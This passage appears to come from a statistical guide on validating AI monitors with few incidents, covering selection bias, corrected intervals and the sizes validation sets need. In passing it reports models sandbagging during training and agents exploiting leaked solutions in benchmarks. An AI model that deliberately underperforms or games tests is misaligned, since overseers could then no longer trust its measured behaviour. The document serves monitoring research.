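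In some of their tests, the researchers run a model on a problem 30 times without an intervention and 30 times with one, such as a hint toward a wrong answer. The measured effect is the difference in how often the target behaviour occurs. The researchers originally kept only the problems with a measured effect above zero, because the monitor has nothing to detect if the intervention changes nothing. But when the true effect is zero, chance alone puts roughly half of the measured effects above zero, which means that many of the problems they kept showed an effect only by chance.

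Keeping only large effects, such as those more than 1.96 times their standard error, removes most of the noise but exaggerates the effects that remain. If a behaviour occurs half of the time with or without the intervention, the true effect is zero. It passes the filter only if its measured effect is at least about 25 percentage points, and the measured effects that pass average about 30 points.

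Cross-fitting avoids this by using different samples for the two jobs:

1. Split the 30 samples in each arm at random, 60/40, into groups of 18 and 12.
2. Use the 18 pairs to decide whether the effect is large enough to keep the problem.
3. If it is, calculate the monitorability score from the other 12, provided they also show a positive effect.
4. Combine the scores of all the problems that qualify.

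The luck that got a problem through the second step doesn't carry over to the third. Requiring a positive effect again still selects partly for luck, but only about 1% of zero-effect problems should pass both checks, compared with roughly half under the original rule.

The new filter changed how OpenAI interpreted one result. In a test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly, monitorability had seemed to drop late in a training run. With cross-fitting, fewer than 10% of the problems qualified from about step 600 onward, which is below the researchers' minimum for reporting a score. The drop was an artefact of selection, because the model had mostly stopped sandbagging on these problems and the monitor was being penalised for not detecting sandbagging that hadn't happened. Monitorability may still have fallen, but the later steps had too few real cases to measure it.

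A developer choosing among monitors could apply the same idea twice, choosing a monitor on one half of the incidents and testing it on the other, then swapping the halves. This is nested cross-validation with two outer folds, so the average of the two results estimates the performance of the selection procedure rather than that of any one monitor.

### The m-out-of-N bootstrap

A developer that wants to choose on all 40 incidents can try to estimate the inflation from the same data and subtract it. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, do this for public leaderboards with a bootstrap, a method that imitates new samples by drawing repeatedly from the cases at hand. With N cases, it works as follows:

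1. Draw m cases at random from the N, with replacement, where m is smaller than N. The researchers mostly use N to the power of 0.9, rounded down, which is 268 for 500 cases and 27 for 40.
2. Score every candidate on those m cases and note which one wins.
3. Subtract that winner's score on all N cases from its score on the m cases. The difference is its luck in this draw.
4. Repeat thousands of times and average the differences.
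5. Multiply the average by √(m/N), because scores on m cases are noisier than scores on N.
6. Subtract the result from the top score on the real leaderboard.

The method scores every candidate on the same cases in each draw, so it accounts for candidates that tend to make the same mistakes. The correction applies to whichever candidate ranks first, and the same draws give corrections for second place, third place and so on.

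The draws have to be smaller than the full set because the observed scores already contain luck. If 50 equally good monitors score between 65% and 93%, the bootstrap treats those differences as real, so luck in the draws decides the winner less often than it should. With bell-curve noise and equally good, independent candidates, the method recovers on average a share of the inflation equal to

1/√(1 + m/N)

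The share is 71% when m equals N, and 77% for 27 draws from 40 incidents. It approaches 100% only when m is a small fraction of N, which requires a large N. The upper limit on recall reduces the share further. In the example with 50 equally good monitors, the correction would average about 9 points, while the true inflation is 13 points.

Xu and colleagues' main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks on which they compared 173 systems. The two leaders were tied at 79.2%, and the correction lowered both to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than this 0.9-point correction. Other ways of drawing the tasks gave corrections of 1.1 to 1.2 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the corrections ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the two largest were on benchmarks with only 50 tasks.

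To check the method, the researchers split each benchmark in half 200 times. They used one half to rank the systems and calculate the correction, then scored the same systems on the other half. The average error in the top score fell from 2.38 points to 0.73. In a simulation with known true scores, the bias in the winner's score fell from 1.41 points to 0.21, but its typical error fell only from 1.97 to 1.55. Removing the bias does not remove ordinary sampling error, so a corrected score still needs a margin of error.

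The method assumes that the pool of candidates is fixed and that the cases are independent draws from one source. Xu and colleagues warn that it may overcorrect when real differences between candidates are about as large as the noise. The method also doesn't account for adaptation to earlier scores, so a developer that rewrote its prompts after seeing which incidents they missed would get a correction that is too small.

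### SIREN

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents SIREN, a method for use after a program has searched for good prompts. SIREN freezes the shortlist of prompts that the search produced and splits a separate pool of cases, which the search never used, in half ten times. In each split, it uses scores on one half to give every prompt a weight, and the other half to measure the shortlist's weighted average performance. It then averages the ten results and calculates a confidence interval that covers the noise in both the measurements and the weights.

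SIREN's estimate describes a rule for choosing from the shortlist, rather than the prompt that came top. The rule picks prompt k at random with probability

exp(sₖ/τ) / Σ exp(sⱼ/τ)

where sₖ is its score between 0 and 1, and τ controls how strongly the rule favours high scores. The experiments used τ = 1, which favours them very weakly. A monitor with a score of 95% would get only 16% more weight than one with a score of 80%. With this setting, SIREN reports something close to the average of the shortlist. A developer that intends to deploy the top scorer needs a different figure.

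The paper's main comparison used two subjects from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions. The highest score in the shortlist was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, while SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points. But the reference value was the performance of SIREN's own rule. When the researchers compared each method's estimate with the performance on fresh data of the choice that method actually makes, the average error was 0.22 points for the top score and 0.24 for SIREN. Most of the apparent bias in the top score was therefore a real difference between the best prompt and a typical one.

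The proof applies to a fixed shortlist and a selection rule that responds smoothly to the scores. Always taking the top scorer isn't smooth, because a tiny change can switch the winner when two scores are nearly equal. In a simulation with close contests, 95% intervals for that rule contained the true value only 89.8% of the time, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% for SIREN's. The guarantee also doesn't cover a search that keeps producing new prompts in response to the evaluation pool, and Zhang and colleagues leave that case to future work.

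### Shrinkage

Shrinkage corrects a score without extra cases by pulling it toward the pool's average. The developer multiplies the monitor's lead over that average by the reliability ratio, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences, and adds the result to the average. In the pool with an average of 80% and a true spread of 5 points, a score of 95% becomes an estimate of about 86%. If the true recalls and the noise both follow bell curves, this monitor's true recall has a 95% chance of lying between about 78% and 93%.

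That range is much narrower than the one from a 20-incident confirmation set because shrinkage uses information from the other 49 monitors. But shrinkage relies on the developer knowing how those monitors vary. With only 50 scores, an estimated spread of 5 points is compatible with a true spread of about 2 to 8 points. The winner's expected recall would be about 81% if the true spread were 2 points and about 89% if it were 8.

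The shape of the distribution can matter even more. Suppose 49 monitors use an old model and one uses a much better new one. Shrinkage would treat most of the new monitor's lead as luck and pull its score down too far. Andrews and colleagues tested shrinkage on estimates of how well children from poor families do in different US neighbourhoods, where the true values didn't follow a bell curve. Depending on the city, the resulting intervals contained the true value between 1% and just over 80% of the time.

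### Intervals that allow for the choice

*Inference conditional on selection* (2026) explains that the ordinary confidence interval for the winner is unreliable because it assumes the developer picked the candidate before seeing the scores. A monitor that catches 38 of 40 incidents has an ordinary 95% interval of 83% to 99%. If the developer tests 50 monitors that each have a true recall of 80%, there is a 33% chance that at least one catches 38 or more. The winner's interval then excludes the true recall, an error that should happen no more than 5% of the time.

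A simultaneous interval corrects this by covering every candidate at once. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of candidates. Each of the 50 monitors gets a 99.9% interval, so the chance that at least one interval is wrong is at most 5%. This bound includes the winner's interval, which now runs from 73% to nearly 100%.

Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, point out that this correction works however the candidates' errors are related. It also works for any way of choosing among the 50, such as picking the cheapest monitor with a decent score. But the interval is wide even when one monitor is so far ahead that luck can't explain its win.

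Their own method, the zoom correction, narrows the interval in that case. A candidate far below the best has almost no chance of scoring highest by luck, so the method allots it almost none of the permitted error. If only 5 of the 50 had a realistic chance of scoring highest, the interval would be about as wide as a Bonferroni interval for 5. However, the method discounts a candidate only when its true score is more than twice the interval's margin below the best. With 40 incidents, that is more than 30 points, so the zoom correction would rarely help with a pool of decent monitors.

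### Inference on winners

Andrews and colleagues correct the score by taking into account how narrowly the winner won. If the runner-up caught 37 incidents, the developer would have picked this monitor only if it scored higher than 37. Its score therefore comes from a bell curve with everything below the runner-up's score cut off. The conditional method works backward from there:

1. Take the other candidates' scores as given, so the cutoff is the runner-up's score.
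2. For each possible true recall, work out the distribution of scores above the cutoff.
3. Report the true recall for which the winner's actual score would be exactly in the middle of that distribution.
4. For a 95% interval, find the true recalls for which the actual score would be at the top 2.5% and the bottom 2.5%.

The resulting estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, and it depends heavily on the runner-up's score. For example, with noise of 6.3 points and a winner at 95%, a runner-up at 85% gives an estimate of about 94% and a lower limit of 78%. If the runner-up scored 92.5% instead, the estimate falls to 86% and the lower limit to about 35%.

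The interval becomes so wide because almost any monitor lucky enough to win would be expected to score just above the cutoff. *Valuing Winners* (2026) notes that the interval could be infinitely long. With only 40 incidents, two monitors often tie for first place, and then this calculation can't give a lower limit.

Andrews and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid method in most cases. It first calculates a very cautious (99.5%) simultaneous interval, then applies the conditional method, assuming that the true value lies inside that interval. The resulting interval is never wider than the simultaneous one. In the neighbourhood data, the average 95% interval was 1.1 percentile points wide without correction, 3.6 with the hybrid method and 21.5 with the conditional method.

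The conditional interval is wider but has a stronger guarantee. For each monitor, it contains the true recall in 95% of the cases where that monitor wins. The hybrid interval contains the winner's true recall 95% of the time, averaged over whichever monitor wins, which is enough for most developers.

The next table applies these methods to one result. The best of 50 monitors caught 38 of 40 incidents, the second best caught 37, and the 50 scores averaged 80% with a standard deviation of 8.1 points.

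| Method | Estimated recall | 95% range | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 95% | 83% to 99% | The developer picked the monitor before testing |
| Shrinkage | 86% | 78% to 93% | True recalls follow a bell curve with a known spread |
| Simultaneous interval | – | 73% to 100% | The developer fixed the list of 50 in advance |
| Conditional method | 86% | 35% to 100% | The noise follows a bell curve of known size |
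| Hybrid method | 86% | 71% to 100% | Same as the conditional method |

Shrinkage gives by far the most useful range, but only because of its assumption about the pool. A developer that has to defend a figure to others can justify the simultaneous interval much more easily. None of these methods is valid if earlier results on the same incidents influenced which monitors were put on the list.

Adding a little randomness to the choice may shorten the conditional intervals, because a narrow win is then less informative about luck. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, report that their method of this kind gives shorter intervals than earlier methods and chooses almost as well as taking the top scorers.

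A correction can also show that luck did little to inflate the top score. In the job-training trial, the San Jose site did far better than the other 12, but a later attempt to copy its programme elsewhere failed. Andrews and colleagues found that the conditional and hybrid corrections changed the San Jose estimate by at most $3, because no other site came close. The attempt probably failed for other reasons, such as lacking the San Jose site's links with local employers.

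### Testing an update against an overrated incumbent

A developer that already has a monitor may only want to know whether a new version is better. The old monitor's inflated score makes the new version look worse by comparison. For example, if the old monitor has a measured recall of 93% but a true recall of 80%, a new version with a true recall of 84% will score about 84% on the same incidents, provided its luck on them is unrelated to the old monitor's. The new version will then look 9 points worse, although it is 4 points better.

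Chen and Li (2026) use this bias as a safeguard in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*. They chose the version of a language model that scored best on a set of cases, trained it further, and compared its scores on the same cases before and after this training. The chosen version's score was 1.3 to 3.3 points too high on average. Only part of that luck carried over to the updated version's score, so the measured gain was 1.1 to 1.8 points too low.

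An estimate that is too low on average can still occasionally show a false success, so they also proved a guarantee for a particular test. The developer counts the repairs, which are cases that only the new version gets right, and the regressions, which are cases that only the old version gets right. The developer then calculates the probability that a fair coin, flipped once for each repair or regression, would land heads at least as many times as there were repairs, and accepts the update if that probability is 5% or less. Nine repairs and one regression pass, at 1.1%, while eight repairs and two regressions narrowly fail, at 5.5%.

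Chen and Li proved that a useless or harmful update has at most a 5% chance of passing, even though the developer chose the incumbent on the same cases, if all of the following hold:

- The cases are independent draws from one source, and so are any fresh cases the developer adds.
- Each answer counts simply as right or wrong, under the same scoring rule for the choice and the test.
- The incumbent was the top scorer on these cases, and the developer had fixed a rule for breaking ties.
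- The developer had settled how it would update each candidate, including the training data and random seeds, without using these cases. It has to train only the winner's update.
- The developer fixed the number of cases and the 5% cutoff before testing the update.

The proof holds however much the candidates' mistakes overlap. It works because a case counts as a repair only if the incumbent got it wrong. Each such mistake made the incumbent less likely to be chosen, so choosing the top scorer makes repairs rarer and regressions more common.

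The fourth condition rules out the way people usually improve monitors. If the developer reads the incidents that the incumbent missed and writes a new prompt to catch them, the new version's score on those incidents is biased upward, and the guarantee no longer applies. The guarantee also fails if the developer tries ten updates and keeps the best. It covers only one update, so the chances of error add up over a series of updates.

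Reusing old cases saves model runs because the developer already has the incumbent's answers to them. With 256 model runs, it can compare the two versions on 256 old cases but only 128 new ones. Reuse helped when improvements were small. In a retrospective analysis of 112 beneficial updates, a test on old and new cases together accepted 99, while a test on new cases alone accepted 86. In the two studies that Chen and Li planned in advance, neither approach led to clearly better accuracy.

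With few incidents, however, it may be impossible for any new monitor to pass the test. If the incumbent caught 37 of 40 incidents, a new monitor can make at most three repairs. Even a perfect monitor would then have a coin-flip probability of 12.5% and fail, because passing requires at least five repairs with no regressions. The test protects the developer from false improvements, but the developer has to find fresh incidents before it can recognise a real one.

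### Combining candidates instead of choosing one

A developer can avoid some of this problem by using several good monitors together. If it chooses the group in advance, selection doesn't inflate the score. Two monitors, each with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate, would together catch 96% of attacks if the system flags anything that either one flags and their misses are independent. The false positive rate would rise to about 2%. If both monitors miss the same attacks, the developer gets the extra false alarms and no extra recall.

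Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much shared mistakes reduce the value of a panel. Nine language models from seven developers judged, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each question had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the majority label as correct. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is approximately

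k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. On the main dataset φ was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above 1/φ, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a similar ceiling for judges that are equally accurate and equally correlated.

The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right 72% of the time, but independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Giving more weight to better judges closed at most 11% of the gap in accuracy between the panel and independent judges.

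The panel was also no better than the best single judge:

| Dataset | Majority vote of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |

Kohli identified the best judge using the same questions that produced its score, so the score is inflated by selection. With 1,000 questions, the inflation is probably no more than 1 or 2 points, which can't explain the result on SNLI but could account for much of the gap on AlphaNLI. A developer with few labelled cases also wouldn't know which judge was best. On MNLI, the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, so the panel was 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random would be on average. Combining judges therefore protected against choosing a poor one, but it was less accurate than choosing a good one.

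Selection bias returns, and is stronger, when a developer chooses which monitors to combine. Fifty monitors make 1,225 possible pairs. If every monitor has a recall of 80% and misses attacks independently, each pair has a true recall of 96%, and about 240 pairs will catch all 40 incidents. A developer that picks one of these pairs will believe its system is perfect, though the pair misses one attack in 25. If the monitors tend to miss the same attacks, true recall is lower, and the 40 incidents may not reveal it. This is especially likely if the developer found those incidents with the same monitors, because an attack that all of them miss would never have entered the set.

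## How large must the validation set be?

With 40 incidents, even a properly corrected score is consistent with a wide range of recalls. The number of positives a developer needs depends on the claim it wants to make. Showing that one monitor rarely misses an attack can take as few as 60 positives, while measuring the recall of 50 monitors to within 5 percentage points can take about 1,500. These figures assume independent cases and correct labels, and real validation sets often lack both.

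### When a monitor misses nothing

Suppose a developer picks one monitor in advance, tests it on 60 incidents, and it catches them all. A monitor with a true miss rate of 5% would do this only 4.6% of the time (0.95 to the power of 60). The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 5%. In general, if a monitor misses none of n positives, the upper limit on its miss rate is

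1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the harms of medical treatments, recommends it for samples of more than 30. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents' reliability, uses it to plan trials and requires a few hundred runs without damage to claim that an agent causes damage in fewer than 1% of runs.

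*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula for any level of confidence. If a monitor catches all n incidents and the developer accepts a chance of error δ, the upper limit on its miss rate is 1 − δ^(1/n), or roughly ln(1/δ)/n. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), the evidence required should depend on how much worse it is to deploy an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. For example, if deploying the unsafe model is 100 times worse, and the developer initially thinks a monitor is equally likely to miss 5% of attacks or none, the developer needs a result that is 100 times less likely if the monitor misses 5% than if it misses none. That takes 90 incidents without a miss.

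Even a monitor with a true miss rate of 1% will miss at least one of 60 incidents about 45% of the time. To support a claim that the miss rate is below 5%, the developer needs 93 incidents if the monitor misses one and 124 if it misses two. The developer also has to fix the number of incidents before testing, because adding more until the limit looks acceptable makes the monitor more likely to pass by chance.

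*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a method for developers who don't want to fix the number of tests in advance. The method calculates an upper limit on the chance that the next test will reveal a new kind of failure. The limit stays valid however often developers check it, so they can stop testing once it is low enough.

### When the perfect monitor was the best of 50

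A perfect score means less if the developer tested 50 monitors and picked the one that got it. The Bonferroni correction applies here too, and leaves each monitor a 0.1% chance of error. It relies on the union bound, which states that the chance of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. For K candidates, the limit on the miss rate becomes

1 − (δ/K)^(1/n) ≈ ln(K/δ)/n

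With 60 incidents and 50 candidates, the limit is about 11% instead of 5%. Lowering the limit to 5% takes 135 incidents. The correction is almost exact if the monitors make independent mistakes, and too cautious if they tend to miss the same attacks. The correction also requires the list of candidates to be fixed in advance.

The same formulas apply to false alarms. If a monitor chosen in advance flags none of 2,000 harmless transcripts, its false positive rate is probably below 0.15%. If the monitor was instead chosen as the best of 50 candidates, the limit is 0.35%. Even a rate of 0.15% would mean 1,500 false alarms in a million harmless transcripts, so a developer that monitors traffic on that scale may want a larger set of harmless transcripts too.

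### Measuring recall to within a few points

Most monitors miss some attacks, so the developer needs to estimate recall rather than rule out a high miss rate. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often an average of independent results can be far from its true value. Combined with the union bound, it gives the number of positives that will put all K measured recalls within ε of the truth, with probability at least 1 − δ:

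n = ln(2K/δ)/(2ε²)

For a margin of 5 points and 95% confidence, this is about 740 positives for one monitor and 1,520 for 50. If every score is within 5 points of its true value, the selected monitor's score can't be inflated by more than 5 points, and regret can't exceed 10 points.

The number of candidates has little effect on the required set size because the chance of a large error falls exponentially as the set grows. Doubling the number of candidates doubles the number of estimates that could be wrong, but about 140 more positives offset this by halving the chance of a large error in each. Going from 50 candidates to 5,000 raises the requirement only from about 1,520 positives to about 2,440. A tighter margin requires many more positives because the typical error shrinks only with the square root of their number. For 50 candidates, halving the margin from 5 points to 2.5 takes four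 times as many positives, or about 6,080.

Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it holds for any recall. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) calculates that an ordinary 95% interval with a margin of 5 percentage points needs about 245 positives if recall is 80% and about 140 if it is 90%. For 50 monitors with recall around 80%, applying the union bound to ordinary intervals gives about 690 positives.

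### Telling two monitors apart

A developer that wants to know which of two monitors is better should test both on the same positives. Incidents that both catch or both miss say nothing about which is better, so the comparison depends on the incidents where they disagree. If the monitors disagree on a share ψ of positives and their recalls differ by d, the number needed is approximately

n = (z_α + z_β)²(ψ − d²)/d²

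Here z_α depends on the accepted risk of falsely declaring the new monitor better, and z_β on the accepted risk of missing a real improvement. For a one-sided test with risks of 5% and 20%, they are 1.64 and 0.84. With these values, if the monitors disagree on 10% of positives and the new one catches 5 percentage points more of them, the developer needs about 240 positives.

The number of attacks needed depends heavily on how often the two monitors disagree. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, which compares medical tests, gives the range of possible disagreement. For monitors with recalls of 80% and 85%, disagreement is 5% if the better one catches everything the other does, and 29% if their misses are independent. The developer would need about 120 attacks in the first case and 710 in the second. Testing each monitor on a separate set of attacks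 would also take about 710 per monitor, so testing both on the same attacks reduces the number per monitor only if they tend to miss the same ones.

The required size also depends on the test. Treating each repair or regression as a coin flip, as Chen and Li do, gives an exact guarantee but often misses real differences. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result, has considerably more power. For example, eight repairs and two regressions narrowly fail the exact test but pass the mid-p version, with a p-value of 3.3%. However, Chen and Li's proof doesn't cover the mid-p version.

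Forty incidents are too few for most comparisons. Suppose a new monitor catches everything the old one catches, plus another 10% of all attacks. With 40 incidents, the exact test would detect this improvement only about 37% of the time.

Fifty monitors form 1,225 pairs. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for every pair tested, including those the developer might not have reported. With a union bound over all pairs, detecting a 5-point gap between two monitors that disagree on 10% of positives requires about 890 positives, compared with 240 without the correction.

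The table collects these results, all for 95% confidence.

| Claim | One monitor or pair, fixed in advance | 50 monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 10%, with no misses | 29 positives | 66 positives |
| Miss rate below 5%, with no misses | 59 positives | 135 positives |
| Recall within 10 points, whatever it is | 185 positives | 380 positives |
| Recall within 5 points, whatever it is | 740 positives | 1,520 positives |
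| Recall within 5 points, if it is about 80% | 245 positives | 690 positives |
| A 5-point gap, with 10% disagreement and 80% power | 240 positives | 890 positives |
| False positive rate below 0.15%, with no false alarms | 2,000 harmless cases | 4,600 harmless cases |

### Error bars for small sets

The most common formula for a margin of error can be badly wrong with a few dozen cases, because it relies on the central limit theorem, which describes how averages behave in large samples. If a monitor catches 38 of 40 incidents, the formula gives a 95% interval for its recall from 88% to 102%. If it catches all 40, the interval has no width, which would mean the developer knew the recall exactly.

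Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this formula on simulated evaluations. Even with 100 cases, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Anglin found that when sets had fewer than 50 cases and recall was high, coverage sometimes fell to 60% or lower.

The Wilson interval is a simple replacement that all of these researchers consider reliable for a single monitor tested on independent cases. It is roughly equivalent to adding two catches and two misses before calculating the margin. For 38 catches in 40, it runs from 83% to 99%.

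The bootstrap doesn't solve the problem, because if a monitor caught all 40 incidents, every sample drawn from them will also show a perfect score. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found bootstrap intervals overconfident in nearly all tests with fewer than 100 cases. The paper's accompanying software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 cases.

For paired comparisons, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method, but Arawjo found that an older interval by Bonett and Price was more reliable in the worst cases and faster to calculate.

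### Related cases count for less

Forty incidents from five attack families contain less information than 40 unrelated ones, because a monitor that misses one attack in a family is likely to miss others. If each family has B incidents and the correlation between results in the same family is ρ, the effective number of positives is

n/(1 + ρ(B − 1))

The denominator is called the design effect. With eight incidents per family and a correlation of 0.1, it is 1.7, so 40 incidents give as much information as about 24 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, they give as much as about 13.

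Five families are too few to show how much recall varies between them, which adds further uncertainty. Anglin recommends an adjustment for this, which halves the effective number of incidents again. At a correlation of 0.1, the 40 incidents then give only about as much information as 12 independent ones. If the monitor caught 32 of the 40, the Wilson interval widens from 65%–90% to about 51%–94%.

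These correlations can be much higher in practice. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Miller calculated the margin of error for Anthropic models on a reading test with several questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the margin, so the test was only about as precise as one with a ninth as many independent questions. On another reading test, the margin widened by only 10%. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how language models play strategic games, allowing for correlation made the intervals for individual models a median of 4.1 times as wide.

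Rerunning a monitor on the same incidents has the same limitation. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) ran coding models 13 times on each of 36 tasks and found design effects between 2.4 and 12.4. Each model's 468 runs therefore gave only as much information as 38 to 195 independent runs would. Repeated runs reduce the noise from variation in a model's answers, but they can't show how it would do on other tasks.

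In Miller's example with 198 questions, sampling 10 answers per question instead of 1 lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. By the same formula, more answers could never bring it below about 6.6. A developer with a fixed budget should therefore look for new kinds of incident before collecting more examples of familiar ones.

### The search for 100 positives

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) used calculations like these to plan the study in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, but struggled to find enough positives. They built scanners, monitors that read agents' transcripts for signs of a faulty test, such as an answer left where the agent could find it.

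A reviewer who never overlooks a flaw must review 59 transcripts without finding one to conclude, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 5% contain a flaw. A reviewer who notices 80% of flaws needs about 75 transcripts, and one who notices half needs about 120. In general, if a reviewer finds no flaws in n transcripts, the upper limit on the share of flawed transcripts is about 3/(nr), where r is the reviewer's recall.

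Measuring the scanners' recall required far more reading. Mohl and colleagues aimed for about 100 confirmed flaws, which they expected to give a margin of error of 8.5 percentage points for a recall of 85%. If one transcript in ten had a flaw, people would have to read about 1,000 transcripts to find that many. To reduce the reading, they sampled equal numbers of flagged and unflagged transcripts from each benchmark where they could. Even so, they confirmed only 10 to 62 examples of each of the four kinds of flaw. For the kind with 10 examples, the interval for one scanner's recall ran from 42% to 100%.

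Sampling this way saves work, but it makes a simple count of catches misleading. For one kind of flaw, unclear instructions about the answer's format, a scanner based on GPT-5.4 caught 14 of the 20 confirmed positives, or 70%. But each unflagged transcript in the sample represented many others that nobody had read. When the researchers weighted the results to account for this, the estimated recall fell to 25%.

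A developer that searches for incidents mainly among flagged transcripts will overestimate recall in the same way. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends reviewing some transcripts that the scanner didn't flag. For rare behaviours, it also suggests first running a broader scanner to find candidates, then checking them by hand.

### Wrong labels

Label errors limit what a developer can measure, and adding more cases with the same error rate doesn't help. If 3 of 60 supposed incidents are harmless, a perfect monitor will appear to miss 5% of attacks. If 4 of 2,000 supposedly harmless transcripts contain attacks, a perfect monitor will appear to have a false positive rate of 0.2%.

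Attacks that reviewers miss can make a monitor look better than it is. Suppose there are 50 attacks and reviewers find the 40 most obvious. The monitor catches 36 of those 40 but only 2 of the other 10. Its recall is 90% on the attacks reviewers found but 76% on all 50.

If the developer rechecks the labels of incidents that the monitor missed, they have to apply the same check to the incidents it caught, or at least to a random sample of them. Rechecking only the misses is less work because there are few of them, but removing mislabelled cases from the misses alone can only raise the monitor's score.

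Using language models to check the labels may not help much. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested this on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs for measuring knowledge of grammar. The models agreed with the majority of human judges on about 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But only 5.5% of the pairs were faulty, so a model could reach high agreement while missing most of them. The models found only 9% to 20% of the faulty pairs, while a single person found 47%.

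Mohl and colleagues also warn against treating human labels as certain. Their reviewers often reasonably disagreed about what counted as a flaw, and may have missed flaws in long transcripts.

### What synthetic positives and AI labels can add

Synthetic positives reduce sampling error but add an unknown bias, because a monitor's recall on them may differ from its recall on real attacks. If this difference is typically b, then even an unlimited number of synthetic positives gives an estimate no more accurate than

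p(1 − p)/b²

real incidents would, where p is the true recall. At a recall of 80%, a typical difference of 5 points makes them worth at most 64 real incidents, and a difference of 10 points makes them worth at most 16. The developer usually doesn't know b, so it can't tell how far to trust the result.

Synthetic positives can be too hard as well as too easy. Mohl and colleagues gave agents access to the correct solution in some runs and counted all of those runs as positives. Many agents ignored the solution and did the task honestly, so the transcripts rarely showed clear evidence of a flaw. When the researchers told agents to reveal that they had the answer, the scanners flagged nearly every transcript, but those cases were much less realistic.

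AI judges can make a limited number of human labels go further. One way to do this is prediction-powered inference, which works as follows when a developer wants the average quality of 1,000 outputs:

1. Have the judge score all 1,000.
2. Have people score a random sample of them.
3. Calculate the average difference between the human and AI scores in that sample.
4. Add this difference to the judge's average over all 1,000.

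The fourth step corrects for a judge that is consistently too generous or too harsh. According to Arawjo, if the squared correlation between the judge's scores and people's scores is 0.4, the method makes 100 human labels as useful as about 150. If it is below 0.2, the judge is too poor to use. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) shows that the developer can gain more by assigning extra human ratings to the kinds of output where the judge predicts people's scores poorly.

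Arawjo warns that a judge's high agreement with people is not a reason to skip the correction. In simulations with ratings on a scale, the risk of a false finding was often highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because even a small bias can look statistically significant when the judge has little random error.

This method saves labelling time, but it can't create incidents. It helps a developer with thousands of unread suspicious transcripts more than a developer that has already found its only 40 attacks.

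### Dividing incidents between choosing and confirming

A developer with 40 real incidents must decide how many to use for choosing a monitor and how many to keep for confirming its recall. The next table shows the trade-off for 50 monitors whose true recalls average 80% with a spread of 5 percentage points.

| Incidents for choosing | Winner's average true recall | Incidents for confirming | Typical error in confirmed recall |
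|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83% | 30 | 7 points |
| 20 | 84% | 20 | 8 points |
| 30 | 85% | 10 | 11 points |
| 40 | 86% | 0 | No confirmation |

In this pool, moving 20 incidents from choosing to confirming lowers recall by about 2 points and reduces the estimate's typical error from 11 points to 7. If the developer needs a trustworthy estimate, it should keep at least half the incidents for confirmation. It should use a larger share for choosing when the monitors differ more. With a spread of 10 points, the chosen monitor's true recall averages 94% when the developer chooses on all 40 incidents but only 88% when it chooses on 10, because several monitors are likely to get a perfect score on so few.

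The developer may be able to avoid most of this trade-off by choosing a monitor using synthetic positives and saving the real incidents for confirmation. Mohl and colleagues used synthetic flaws to develop their scanners but not in the final test. Storf and colleagues found that rankings of prompts stabilized at about 1,000 synthetic transcripts, which a developer can generate. The synthetic ranking may not match the ranking on real attacks, but the confirmation set will at least give an estimate of the chosen monitor's recall that is not inflated by the selection.

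A compromise is to pick a few finalists on synthetic positives and test them all on the real incidents. If one of three finalists catches all 40, the union bound limits its miss rate to 9.7%. The limit would be 7.2% for a single finalist and 16% for the best of 50. The developer has to count every monitor it tests on these incidents, including any it tries after the first choice does badly.

### What ten incidents can show

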